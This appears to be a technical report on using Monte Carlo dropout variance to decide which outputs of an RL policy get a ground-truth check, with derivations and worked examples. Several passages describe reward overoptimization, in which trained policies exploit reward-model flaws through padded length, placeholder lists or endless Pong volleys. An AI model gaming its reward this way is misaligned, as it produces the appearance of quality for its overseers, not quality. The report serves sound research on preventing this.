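# Using Monte Carlo dropout to decide when a learned reward model needs a ground-truth check during reinforcement learning

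## Why a learned reward needs occasional expensive checks

Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, an evaluator scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. For many tasks, the evaluator that people would trust is slow or expensive, such as a human expert, a physics simulation, a long test run, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Training requires a score for every output, often many thousands, so developers usually do the routine scoring with a reward model, a second model trained to predict the trusted evaluator's score.

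A learned reward model's predictions are sometimes wrong, and reinforcement learning tends to make them worse. One remedy is to use a trusted evaluator only on outputs whose predicted score looks doubtful. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout can identify those outputs with fairly little computation. The reward model scores the same output several times, each time with a different random set of its units switched off, and the output goes to the evaluator if the scores vary widely. Nobody appears to have published a training run that used MC dropout this way with an expensive evaluator and also reported the share of outputs sent to it. The case for the method therefore rests on studies of its parts, and many of those studies used other estimates of uncertainty.

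### Fitting a reward model

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response, so a response usually gets a single score. The reward model is typically also a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of prompt $x$ and response $y$ into one number, $r(x,y)$.

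The reward model's training loss depends on the type of label. If the trusted evaluator returns a rating, the model can learn by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the rating. If the evaluator returns only "correct" or "incorrect", the model learns to predict the probability that an answer is correct, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true label.

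Human labels often come as comparisons instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

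$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected comparisons. For a single comparison, the loss is 0.13 if the response people chose leads by two points and 2.13 if the response they rejected leads by two points.

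The formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding five points to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with another score. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their predicted rewards to zero mean and constant spread before training on them.

### Scores within a group

Several current training algorithms also work on differences. They sample a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and compute for each an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it did than its companions. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses

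$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues tested on language models in *Back to Basics* (2024), subtracts from each score the mean of the other scores in the group and does not divide by the spread. If GRPO also skips the division, the two advantages differ only by a constant factor of $G/(G-1)$, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows. Both methods make outputs with positive advantage more likely and outputs with negative advantage less likely.

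Suppose four answers to one question deserve rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the reward model scores all four too high by the same amount, the advantages stay the same. If it overrates only the worst answer, at 0.9, all four advantages change, to 1, −1, −1 and 1. The update then promotes the worst answer as strongly as the best and pushes down the two middling answers, which the reward model scored correctly.

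Dividing by the spread can also amplify small errors in the reward model. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as the first set above. If those small differences are only error in the reward model, they still affect the update as strongly as the larger differences in the first set.

### What happens when training leans on the reward model too long

Training pushes a policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some of these outputs are good, but others score well only because of flaws in the reward model. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

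*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which a cheap judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores began to fall. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, with 16 responses per prompt. The cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, scored each response against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for that prompt. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge at twenty times the price, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of 1,000 hard medical prompts. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

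Both curves come from AI judges, and the stronger judge is only a stand-in for ground truth. But a judge that was merely too strict would lower its whole curve by a constant, not make it fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't rule out a strong judge whose errors change along with the policy. A real decline is the more likely explanation, because late in training the responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and those to the science questions all reached the length limit.

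The paper's remedy leaves out a random share of the *grading criteria* at each training step, so that no single criterion is a fixed target. With about half the criteria dropped, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 2 points higher on the medical questions and 7 points higher on the science questions. The paper's title invites confusion with MC dropout, but this method switches off no units inside a network and doesn't estimate uncertainty. The results are therefore not evidence that dropout variance can find bad scores.

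The historical measurement of the effect is that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels they let a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the result. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, a measure of how far training has moved it. Under reinforcement learning the true score followed

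$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that distance does harm. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and so a later peak. More comparisons helped as well, although below about 2,000 of them the reward models did little better than chance.

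Gao and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. If the reward model's score is the truth plus independent noise, selecting high scores partly selects for noise that happens to be positive, so true quality rises more slowly than the score. Under their assumptions about the noise, this alone cannot make true quality fall. They attributed the fall mainly to the policy's drift away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, in which case the reward model keeps favoring length well past the point where it helps.

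More labels postpone the problem, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, fit the law closely ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). When the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to about the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The theory assumes, however, that whoever picks the pairs doesn't know which responses later prompts will make relevant, or anything about those responses' rewards. A gate picks from the outputs the policy is currently producing, so the law does not directly apply to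 it, and experiments are needed to find out whether a gate does better.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Gao and colleagues' two mechanisms correspond roughly to the standard distinction between *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), defines epistemic uncertainty as the kind that stems from a model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data.

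If a reward model was trained only on answers shorter than a page, its score for a ten-page answer is epistemically uncertain, and a few dozen labeled long answers would help. The uncertainty is aleatoric when experienced physicians split evenly on whether a short medical answer is suitably cautious or evasive. More ratings would measure that split more exactly, but they would not help predict how the next physician will vote.

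A gate should respond mainly to the first kind of uncertainty, where the reward model has too few labels, because a check then both corrects the current score and supplies a label the model lacks. For the physicians' answer, a check adds only one more noisy rating. The distinction matters a good deal when the check is a human rating, but much less when the check always gives the same verdict on the same output, as a proof checker does.

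### The gated loop

In outline, training with a dropout gate goes like this:

```
repeat:
    for each prompt:
        sample a group of outputs from the policy
        for each output:
            score it T times with the reward model, dropout on
            score    = mean of the T scores
            variance = variance of the T scores
            if variance > threshold:
                reward = ground-truth check of the output
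                save the output and its result
            else:
                reward = score
        compute advantages within the group
    update the policy
    record the trigger rate (outputs checked / outputs sampled)
    from time to time, retrain the reward model on the saved results
```

Here the checked result replaces the predicted score, which is the simplest choice but requires both to be on the same scale. The gate triggers a check only when the variance is high, so a *confident error*, a wrong score with low variance, enters the update unchecked.

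The retraining step addresses the drift that Gao and colleagues described. To estimate its value, they assumed that training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, the final true score rises by $\beta d \log k$. This gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so retraining does not reduce the losses from noise. They expected the formula to fail for very many short stages, and they did not test it.

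### Where the idea came from

Roboticists were choosing which outputs an expert should rate during training before this was done with language models, and they called it active reward learning. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a robot hand to grasp a box while a person rated some of its attempts. Their reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an expected rating and a standard deviation $\sigma$. After each round of attempts, the algorithm picked the most promising outcome and requested a rating only if $\sigma/\sqrt{\beta}$ exceeded a threshold, where $\beta$ here is the estimated variance of the noise in the person's ratings. Dividing by $\sqrt{\beta}$ keeps the algorithm from requesting ratings to resolve differences that rating noise could explain. The algorithm updated the reward model with each rating and trained the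 policy on the model's new predictions.

Three trials of 150 attempts each needed 6, 12 and 27 ratings, or 4%, 8% and 18% of the attempts. The third trial needed the most because a thumb joint failed partway through. The old grasp stopped working, and the new attempts were unlike any that had been rated, so requests for ratings rose sharply. In simulation, raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 roughly halved requests and moderately reduced performance, while a much larger increase stopped the robot from learning the task at all.

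Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks in video games and simulated robotics, using human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. They trained three reward models, each on a different resampling of the same human comparisons between video clips. They generated about ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. This method uses ensemble variance to rank candidates instead of applying a threshold. They used dropout only in some domains, to prevent overfitting. They called the method "a crude approximation", and its benefit was mixed. On some tasks, it led to worse performance than picking pairs at random.

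Their evidence for continued checking was stronger. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policies did poorly. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless, repeating volleys.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one reason why variance can be a poor guide to what to check. In its example, a robot gathers food for a person whose tastes are unknown. Only two routes could be the best one. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the ratings of those two foods cannot affect the choice, however uncertain they are. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, instead of all four foods. Similarly, within a group of outputs for one prompt, uncertainty that would move all the scores up or down together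 does not affect the advantages, so the variance of a single score can overstate the value of checking that output.

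## Computing a reward score's uncertainty with dropout

Dropout is a training technique for preventing overfitting. At each training step it sets a random selection of a network's units to zero, which keeps the network from depending too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, so the reward model gives the same output the same score every time. MC dropout leaves it on, so the score varies between forward passes.

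Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed the method. Applied to a reward model, it has four steps:

1. Train the reward model with dropout at rate $p$, the probability of zeroing each unit.
2. Leave dropout on when scoring. For each pass, draw a new random *mask*, which determines the units to zero.
3. Run $T$ passes on the same prompt and response, which gives scores $r_1,\dots,r_T$.
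4. Compute their mean and variance:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-\bar r)^2.$$

If four passes give 1.2, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.6, the mean score is 2.0 and the dropout variance is 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58.

Standard software turns dropout off when a developer switches a network to evaluation mode. With dropout off, all $T$ scores are identical, so their variance is zero and the gate never sends anything to the ground-truth check. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) used dropout on networks that approximate airflow and car-crash simulations. They kept the dropout layers random and put the rest of the network in evaluation mode.

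The method needs no change to the network's design, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani's variance formula also adds a constant for noise in the labels. This report leaves that constant out of the dropout variance because it is the same for every output and so can't affect which outputs look most uncertain.

Gal and Ghahramani warn against treating a model's predicted probability as its confidence, because the probability can be close to 1 for inputs far from the training data. Suppose a reward model predicts the probability that an answer is correct, and its raw score for an unusual answer is 6, which the function $\sigma$ converts to 99.8%. If three dropout passes give raw scores of −2, 6 and 14, the probabilities are 12%, 99.8% and nearly 100%, with an average of 71%. The single prediction of 99.8% doesn't show how much the passes differ.

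### The Bayesian argument

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well. The more their predicted scores for a new output differ, the less the data determine that score. In Bayesian statistics, the *posterior* is the probability distribution over the weights given the data, and the spread of predictions across it is the epistemic uncertainty. Computing the exact posterior of a large network is infeasible, but Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout training already approximates it.

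1. Choose a simpler distribution over the weights, $q(\omega)$, to stand in for the posterior. A draw from $q$ takes a fixed set of weight matrices and zeroes some columns at random, which has the same effect as zeroing random units.
2. Adjust the fixed matrices to bring $q$ as close as possible to the posterior, measured by KL divergence. This is equivalent to minimizing

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int q(\omega)\,\log p(y_n \mid x_n,\omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big),$$

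where the first term penalizes a poor fit to the $N$ labels and the second penalizes distance from the *prior* $p(\omega)$, the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

3. Estimate the first term with one random draw of the weights per training example. The result is the ordinary training loss with dropout on.
4. Assume a Gaussian prior. The second term is then approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is the usual *weight decay*.

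Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits $q$. Each mask sampled at scoring time is a draw from $q$, and the variance of the $T$ scores estimates the variance across the posterior.

The argument shows that training looks for the best available $q$, which may still be a poor match because every network $q$ can produce is the same trained network with some units missing. The argument also assumes training with dropout, but Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discretizing Reward Models* that developers usually train reward models without it. They write that MC dropout then does not estimate epistemic uncertainty exactly, though they found it useful in practice.

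Gal and Ghahramani's best-known demonstration used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. They trained networks on the series and had them predict values well past its end. There, a network with dropout off confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With MC dropout, the prediction was no more sensible, but its uncertainty was large. A gate needs this behavior because it only has to detect bad scores, which the ground-truth check can then correct.

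### What the variance measures in a linear head

The simplest case shows what goes into the number. Suppose the reward model ends in a linear *head*, a final layer that multiplies each feature $h_i$ from the rest of the network (the *backbone*) by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Without dropout the score is $r=\sum_i w_i h_i$. Most software uses *inverted dropout*, which divides the surviving features by $1-p$ to keep the average score unchanged. With dropout on the features,

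$$r = \sum_i \frac{z_i}{1-p}\,w_i h_i, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ 0 & \text{with probability } p.\end{cases}$$

Each $z_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so $z_i/(1-p)$ has variance $p(1-p)/(1-p)^2 = p/(1-p)$. The masks of different units are independent, so the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i h_i)^2.$$

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, derives an equivalent result for linear regression but uses $p$ for the probability of *keeping* a unit, as Gal and Ghahramani's paper does. At a dropout rate of 0.1, confusing the two conventions would change the factor from 1/9 to 9 and make the variance 81 times too large.

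Two outputs that both score 2.0 can have different standard deviations at $p=0.1$. For output A, the contributions $w_i h_i$ of four units are 2, −1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their squares sum to 5.5, which gives a variance of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.78. For output B, each of the four units contributes 0.5, so the squares sum to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

A's score is more variable because it depends heavily on one unit and because a large positive contribution partly cancels a negative one. In this case, the variance measures how the score is spread over units. That is plausibly related to error, because a score that would collapse without one feature may rest on a shortcut, and large contributions of opposite sign may mean that the output combines features that rarely appeared together in the reward model's training data. But a unit can also contribute heavily because it detects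 the right thing. Doubling every contribution quadruples the variance, so outputs with extreme scores also tend to look more uncertain.

### Dropout variance and the amount of data

The number of training labels does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the variance only through the weights and features that training produces. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but critics of MC dropout have objected that dropout variance does not necessarily shrink.

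Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) make this objection in general form in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Duplicating every example in a dataset doesn't change the training loss, because the loss is an average over examples. For any network trained with a fixed dropout rate, the best weights and the distribution of dropout scores therefore stay the same, so the network would be exactly as uncertain after training on a thousand copies of the data as on one.

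They call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and the result is harmless for some kinds of label. For example, a thousand copies of a proof checker's verdict on one proof contain no more information than one copy. But a thousand people independently giving the same rating would be much stronger evidence than one person's rating, and the dropout variance could still be the same in both cases.

Dropout variance can even rise as the reward model gets more labels. Suppose the model has a single feature that equals 1 for every output, and every label is 2. If the noise and the prior both have variance 1, exact Bayesian inference gives the score a variance of $1/(N+1)$ after $N$ labels, which is 0.1 after nine labels and 0.01 after 99. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the formula for the best weight in *Deep Insights* leads to a variance of 0.29 after nine labels and 0.35 after 99. The variance rises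 because weight decay shrinks the weight less as labels are added, and a larger weight produces a larger variance.

The same formula can give unfamiliar outputs low uncertainty. If a feature was zero throughout the training data, weight decay pulls its weight to zero, so a large value of that feature in a new output adds no dropout variance. Exact Bayesian inference would leave that weight as uncertain as it was before training and would give the output high uncertainty. A deep network's features are rarely so cleanly separated, but Tangsali and colleagues warn that the spread across passes in deep networks is also not guaranteed to rise for unfamiliar inputs, because it does not explicitly measure distance from the training data.

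The variance grew on the Mauna Loa data probably because those networks used rectified linear units, whose outputs can keep growing as the input moves away from the training data. Larger features make larger contributions to the output, which increases the variance. Gal and Ghahramani also tried tanh units, which level off, and for that network they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty easier to see. Many current language models rescale their final representation to a roughly fixed length, so the variance of a linear head on top of one can't grow much in this way.

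One reply to the objection is to learn the dropout rate during training. *Deep Insights* proves for linear regression that the optimal rate then goes to zero as the data grow without limit, and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept much of the criticism. They write that at a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but it also needs those weights to fit the data. They call this a "degeneracy" and propose learning the rate instead. Osband and colleagues respond that learned rates improve the approximation, but without any guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

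A gate also requires less of the variance than the reinforcement learning methods that Osband and colleagues discuss. In those methods, an agent chooses actions by sampling from the posterior, so the posterior's absolute width determines how much the agent explores. A gate compares outputs under a single trained reward model, and the developer can set the threshold after looking at the variances that model produces. If every variance is five times too large, the developer can make the threshold five times higher. The gate does need the outputs with the least accurate scores to have the highest variances, and neither the lemma nor the Bayesian argument establishes whether they do.

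Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, raise a separate objection to the second step of the Bayesian argument that does not depend on the amount of data. Under dropout, $q$ puts all its probability on a limited set of points, because each group of weights is either at its trained value or at zero. A Gaussian prior gives any such set a probability of exactly zero, so the KL divergence between $q$ and the prior is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had worked around this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. Hron and colleagues prove that this workaround and another, which rounds the weights to a grid, lead to the same limit, a "quasi-KL" divergence. Minimizing it gives the same training gradients as before, so nothing changes in practice, but they leave open whether the result is a sensible approximation to the posterior.

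### Comparing two outputs with the same mask

Group-based training algorithms use differences between scores, so the uncertainty that matters is often the uncertainty of a difference. It depends on whether the two outputs get the same masks. With a separate mask for each output, their variances add. With one mask for both in each pass, a unit that contributes equally to the two scores cancels out:

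$$\mathrm{Var}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \big(w_i h_i^A - w_i h_i^B\big)^2.$$

For outputs A and B above, the contributions differ by 1.5, −1.5, 0 and 0. The difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.71 with a shared mask and 0.85 with independent masks.

The gap is much wider for similar outputs. Suppose output C matches A except that its last unit contributes 0.4 instead of 0.5, so A's score is 0.1 higher. With independent masks, the standard deviation of that difference is 1.10, and the ranking looks nearly random. With a shared mask it is 0.03, and A scores higher in nearly every pass. Responses to the same prompt often have much in common, so the choice of masks can matter a good deal within a group.

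The Bayesian interpretation of dropout supports using the same mask to score outputs A and B. As Gal and colleagues explain, each mask corresponds to one function drawn from the posterior. Using different masks therefore compares one function's score for A with another function's score for B. For the same reason, both responses in a pair should get the same mask when the reward model is trained on human comparisons. Dropout layers normally draw a separate mask for each item in a batch, so a developer has to program the sharing.

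There are several ways to turn the paired scores into one number. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) applies MC dropout to a reward model trained on preferences between segments of robot behavior. One of its measures is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of passes that favor the first segment. This is highest when the passes split evenly. Another is *information gain*, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

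The two measures give very different results for near-ties. Suppose half the passes give the first output a 51% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 49%. Then $q(1-q)$ is at its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain is only 0.0003 bits, because every pass rates the outputs as about equally good. If half the passes give 95% and the other half 5%, $q(1-q)$ is still 0.25, but the information gain is 0.71 bits. A gate based on the vote alone would use ground-truth checks on pairs that the reward model consistently rates as about equal.

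### Dropout variance inside a reinforcement learning run

Viswanathan and colleagues used dropout variance to compare responses during reinforcement learning on a language model, without any ground-truth checks. They were concerned that reward models give very different scores to equally good answers. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored correct answers from −1.3 down to −19.3 and one wrong answer at −18.8.

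Their method estimates the probability that two responses' true rewards lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other. It groups responses for which that probability is high, then replaces each response's score with its group's rank. The estimate treats the two responses' scores as independent and adds their variances. By the reasoning above, this overstates the uncertainty about the difference when the same units shift both scores in the same direction.

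They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO using four reward models and two settings of the KL penalty, and tested the results on three benchmarks. The grouped rewards beat the raw scores by more than one standard deviation in ten of the 24 comparisons, and were never significantly worse. However, in one comparison the average math score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run collapsed, though some runs with raw scores also collapsed in this way.

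These results suggest that MC dropout is practical. They are weaker evidence that its variance estimates are good, because no version of the experiment kept the grouping but gave every response the same variance. Most of the benefit may come from rounding similar scores to the same value. Simply averaging four dropout scores did not improve on the raw reward model in these tests.

### The arbitrary offset in preference scores

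Training a reward model on comparisons causes another problem for a gate that evaluates one output at a time. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so the scores for each prompt $x$ can include their own arbitrary offset $d_x$. The labels don't determine this offset, so it depends on incidental factors such as the initial weights and the strength of weight decay. Viswanathan and colleagues include such an offset in their mathematical model of a reward.

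The offset still adds to the dropout variance. Suppose a fifth unit responds to the prompt and contributes 6 to the scores of both A and B. Both scores rise from 2 to 8, and the predicted preference between them stays the same. But the standard deviation of A's score rises from 0.78 to 2.15, and B's from 0.33 to 2.03. The two outputs now look almost equally uncertain, and a gate with a threshold of 1 would send both to the ground-truth check instead of neither. Across many prompts, such a gate would tend to pick those with large offsets.

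Subtracting the group average within each pass removes the offset. For a group of $G$ outputs, use the same mask for all of them in pass $t$ and compute

$$c_i^{(t)} = r_i^{(t)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j^{(t)}.$$

The variance of $c_i^{(t)}$ across passes measures the uncertainty of output $i$'s score relative to its group. This relative score is the numerator of the GRPO advantage. In the example, the subtraction cancels the fifth unit's contribution completely. Independent masks would prevent this, because the unit would be present in some scores and missing from others.

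Reward models trained on ratings or on correct/incorrect verdicts don't have this problem. Their labels fix the level of each score, so the variance of a single output is meaningful by itself.

### Dropout in the head or throughout the network

Dropout can apply to the head alone or to layers throughout the reward model. With head-only dropout, the backbone, which takes most of the compute, runs once per output, and only the small final layer runs $T$ times. Shin and colleagues applied dropout only to the last layer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes a similar design for a language model whose own response probabilities serve as the reward. This design places dropout just before the layer that predicts the next word and applies $K$ masks to the representation the model has already computed.

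If the head is linear, no sampling is needed, because the formula for $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ gives the exact variance from one pass, and the formula for $\mathrm{Var}(r_A-r_B)$ does the same for a difference with a shared mask. The dropout rate used in scoring then matters very little. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.1 multiplies every variance by 5.4, so the outputs' ranking by variance stays the same, and a threshold 5.4 times higher sends the same outputs to the ground-truth check.

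The disadvantage of head-only dropout is that it treats the backbone's features as certain. If the backbone represents a strange output in almost the same way as a familiar one, every mask on the head gives the two almost the same score, so their variances are almost the same too. Dropout throughout the network also varies the features, so it can in principle detect some of these cases, but it requires $T$ full passes and has no simple formula for the result. Tangsali and colleagues placed dropout at many points inside their networks but not in the final layer.

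Four full passes may still add only modestly to total training time, because generating the responses and updating the policy usually take most of that time. In Viswanathan and colleagues' GRPO runs, which used four passes at a dropout rate of 0.02, the method increased average running time by 15%. Throughput fell from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute. The standard deviation was about 8 in both cases, so the exact slowdown is uncertain.

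The dropout rate needs more care when dropout covers the whole network. *Deep Insights* reports that lower rates reduce the estimated uncertainty, that larger models need higher rates, and that developers can choose a rate by testing several on held-out data. A reward model trained without dropout was never trained with units missing, so a high rate at scoring time may distort its scores instead of measuring their uncertainty. A simple safeguard is to compare the mean of the dropout scores with the score computed without dropout. If they differ substantially on outputs similar to the training data, the rate is probably too high.

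### The number of passes

The variance computed from $T$ passes is itself an estimate, and with few passes it is a rough one. If the scores are approximately normally distributed, its relative error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{T-1}}.$$

| Passes $T$ | Relative error of the variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 12 | 43% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 201 | 10% |

This error causes wrong decisions about which outputs to check. Under the same normal approximation, an output whose true dropout variance is twice the threshold has a 32% chance of getting an estimate below the threshold, and so missing its check, with four passes and about a 10% chance with 12. An output whose true variance is half the threshold triggers an unnecessary check 11% of the time with four passes and 2% of the time with 12.

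Viswanathan and colleagues found that the number of passes made almost no difference, but in a different kind of test. They used the "Ties" part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where each prompt has at least one correct answer, often several, and at least three wrong ones. They grouped the answers as described above, then averaged two measures: how often correct answers scored clearly higher than wrong ones, and how often equally good answers got nearly equal scores. For Skywork V1, the average was 70.8 with three passes, 70.9 with four, 70.7 with eight and 70.9 with 12.

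These figures are weak evidence that a gate can work with only three or four passes. Skywork V1's raw scores, without dropout or grouping, averaged 70.8 on the same measures, so the method had almost no effect in this test, which therefore shows little about how many passes it needs. In the paper's main comparison, grouping with four passes reached 74.9. The grouping rule may also depend only weakly on the variance. It used a $\Delta$ of 10 points for this model, and if the dropout standard deviations are much smaller than that, two responses are grouped mostly because their scores are less than 10 points apart. A gate compares the variance itself with a threshold, so errors in the variance affect it much more.

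A developer can measure the effect by first scoring a few hundred of the policy's outputs with 200 passes each, which gives variances accurate to about 10%. The developer can then rescore the same outputs with 4, 8 and 16 passes, count how many of the gate's decisions change, and check whether the extra passes cost less than the mistaken checks they prevent.

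## Testing whether the uncertainty finds the reward model's errors

A gate is worth having only if the reward model's errors cluster among the outputs with the highest dropout variance. The Bayesian argument for dropout doesn't guarantee this, but a developer can find out before training starts, at the price of a few hundred ground-truth checks:

1. Collect outputs that played no part in training the reward model, and run the ground-truth check on every one.
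2. Score each output with dropout on, using the same rate, masks and number of passes as the planned gate.
3. Decide which of the mean scores are wrong.
4. Sort the outputs by variance and count the errors in the most uncertain 5%, 10% and 20%.

The definition of an error depends on the type of label. For a correct/incorrect verdict, a score is wrong if the predicted probability falls on the wrong side of 50%. For a rating, the developer can set a tolerance or use the squared error. For human comparisons, the test needs pairs of responses, and the reward model is wrong if it ranks a pair in the opposite order from the human. The developer then sorts the pairs by the variance of the score difference, with each dropout mask applied to both responses. If the policy will train with GRPO, it makes more sense to test scores relative to their group's average, because an error that shifts a whole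 group equally does no harm.

### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose we sort ten test outputs from highest variance to lowest, and the reward model is wrong about the ones in places 1, 3 and 8. Checking the top three would catch two of the errors. The error in eighth place is a confident one, with low variance, so the gate would catch it only by checking eight of the ten outputs.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole ordering in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct score. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of an error and a correct score, and the error has the higher variance in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. A random ordering gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1.

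The gate can leave most errors uncorrected even when the AUROC looks respectable. The table assumes that 10% of the scores are wrong, that the gate checks 10% of the outputs, and that the logarithm of the variance follows a normal distribution with the same spread for errors and correct scores.

| AUROC | Errors the gate catches | Error rate among unchecked scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10.0% |
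| 0.6 | 17% | 9.3% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 8.2% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 4.9% |

A *risk-coverage curve* shows this trade-off at every threshold. Coverage is the share of outputs that the reward model scores alone, which is one minus the trigger rate. Risk is the average error among those outputs. In the ten-output example, the risk is 30% at full coverage, 22% after one check and 14% after three, and it reaches zero only after eight. If the curve is flat, the variance carries no information about errors. Unlike AUROC, the curve can also account for the size of each error, which matters because larger errors distort the advantages more.

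Both measures are imprecise on a small test set. With 500 outputs and 50 errors, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to tell a useful gate from a useless one, but not to choose between two estimators whose AUROCs differ by a few hundredths.

Beating a random ordering is also too weak a test. A reward model that predicts the probability of a correct answer provides an uncertainty estimate from one ordinary pass, because a prediction near 50% is more doubtful than one near 0% or 100%. The length of the output and the size of its score also require no extra passes. The extra passes that dropout requires are worthwhile only if it finds more errors than these simpler signals do on the same labels.

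### Calibration measures something else

Many papers judge uncertainty by *calibration*, which means agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by predicted probability and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{mean prediction in } B_m\,\big|.$$

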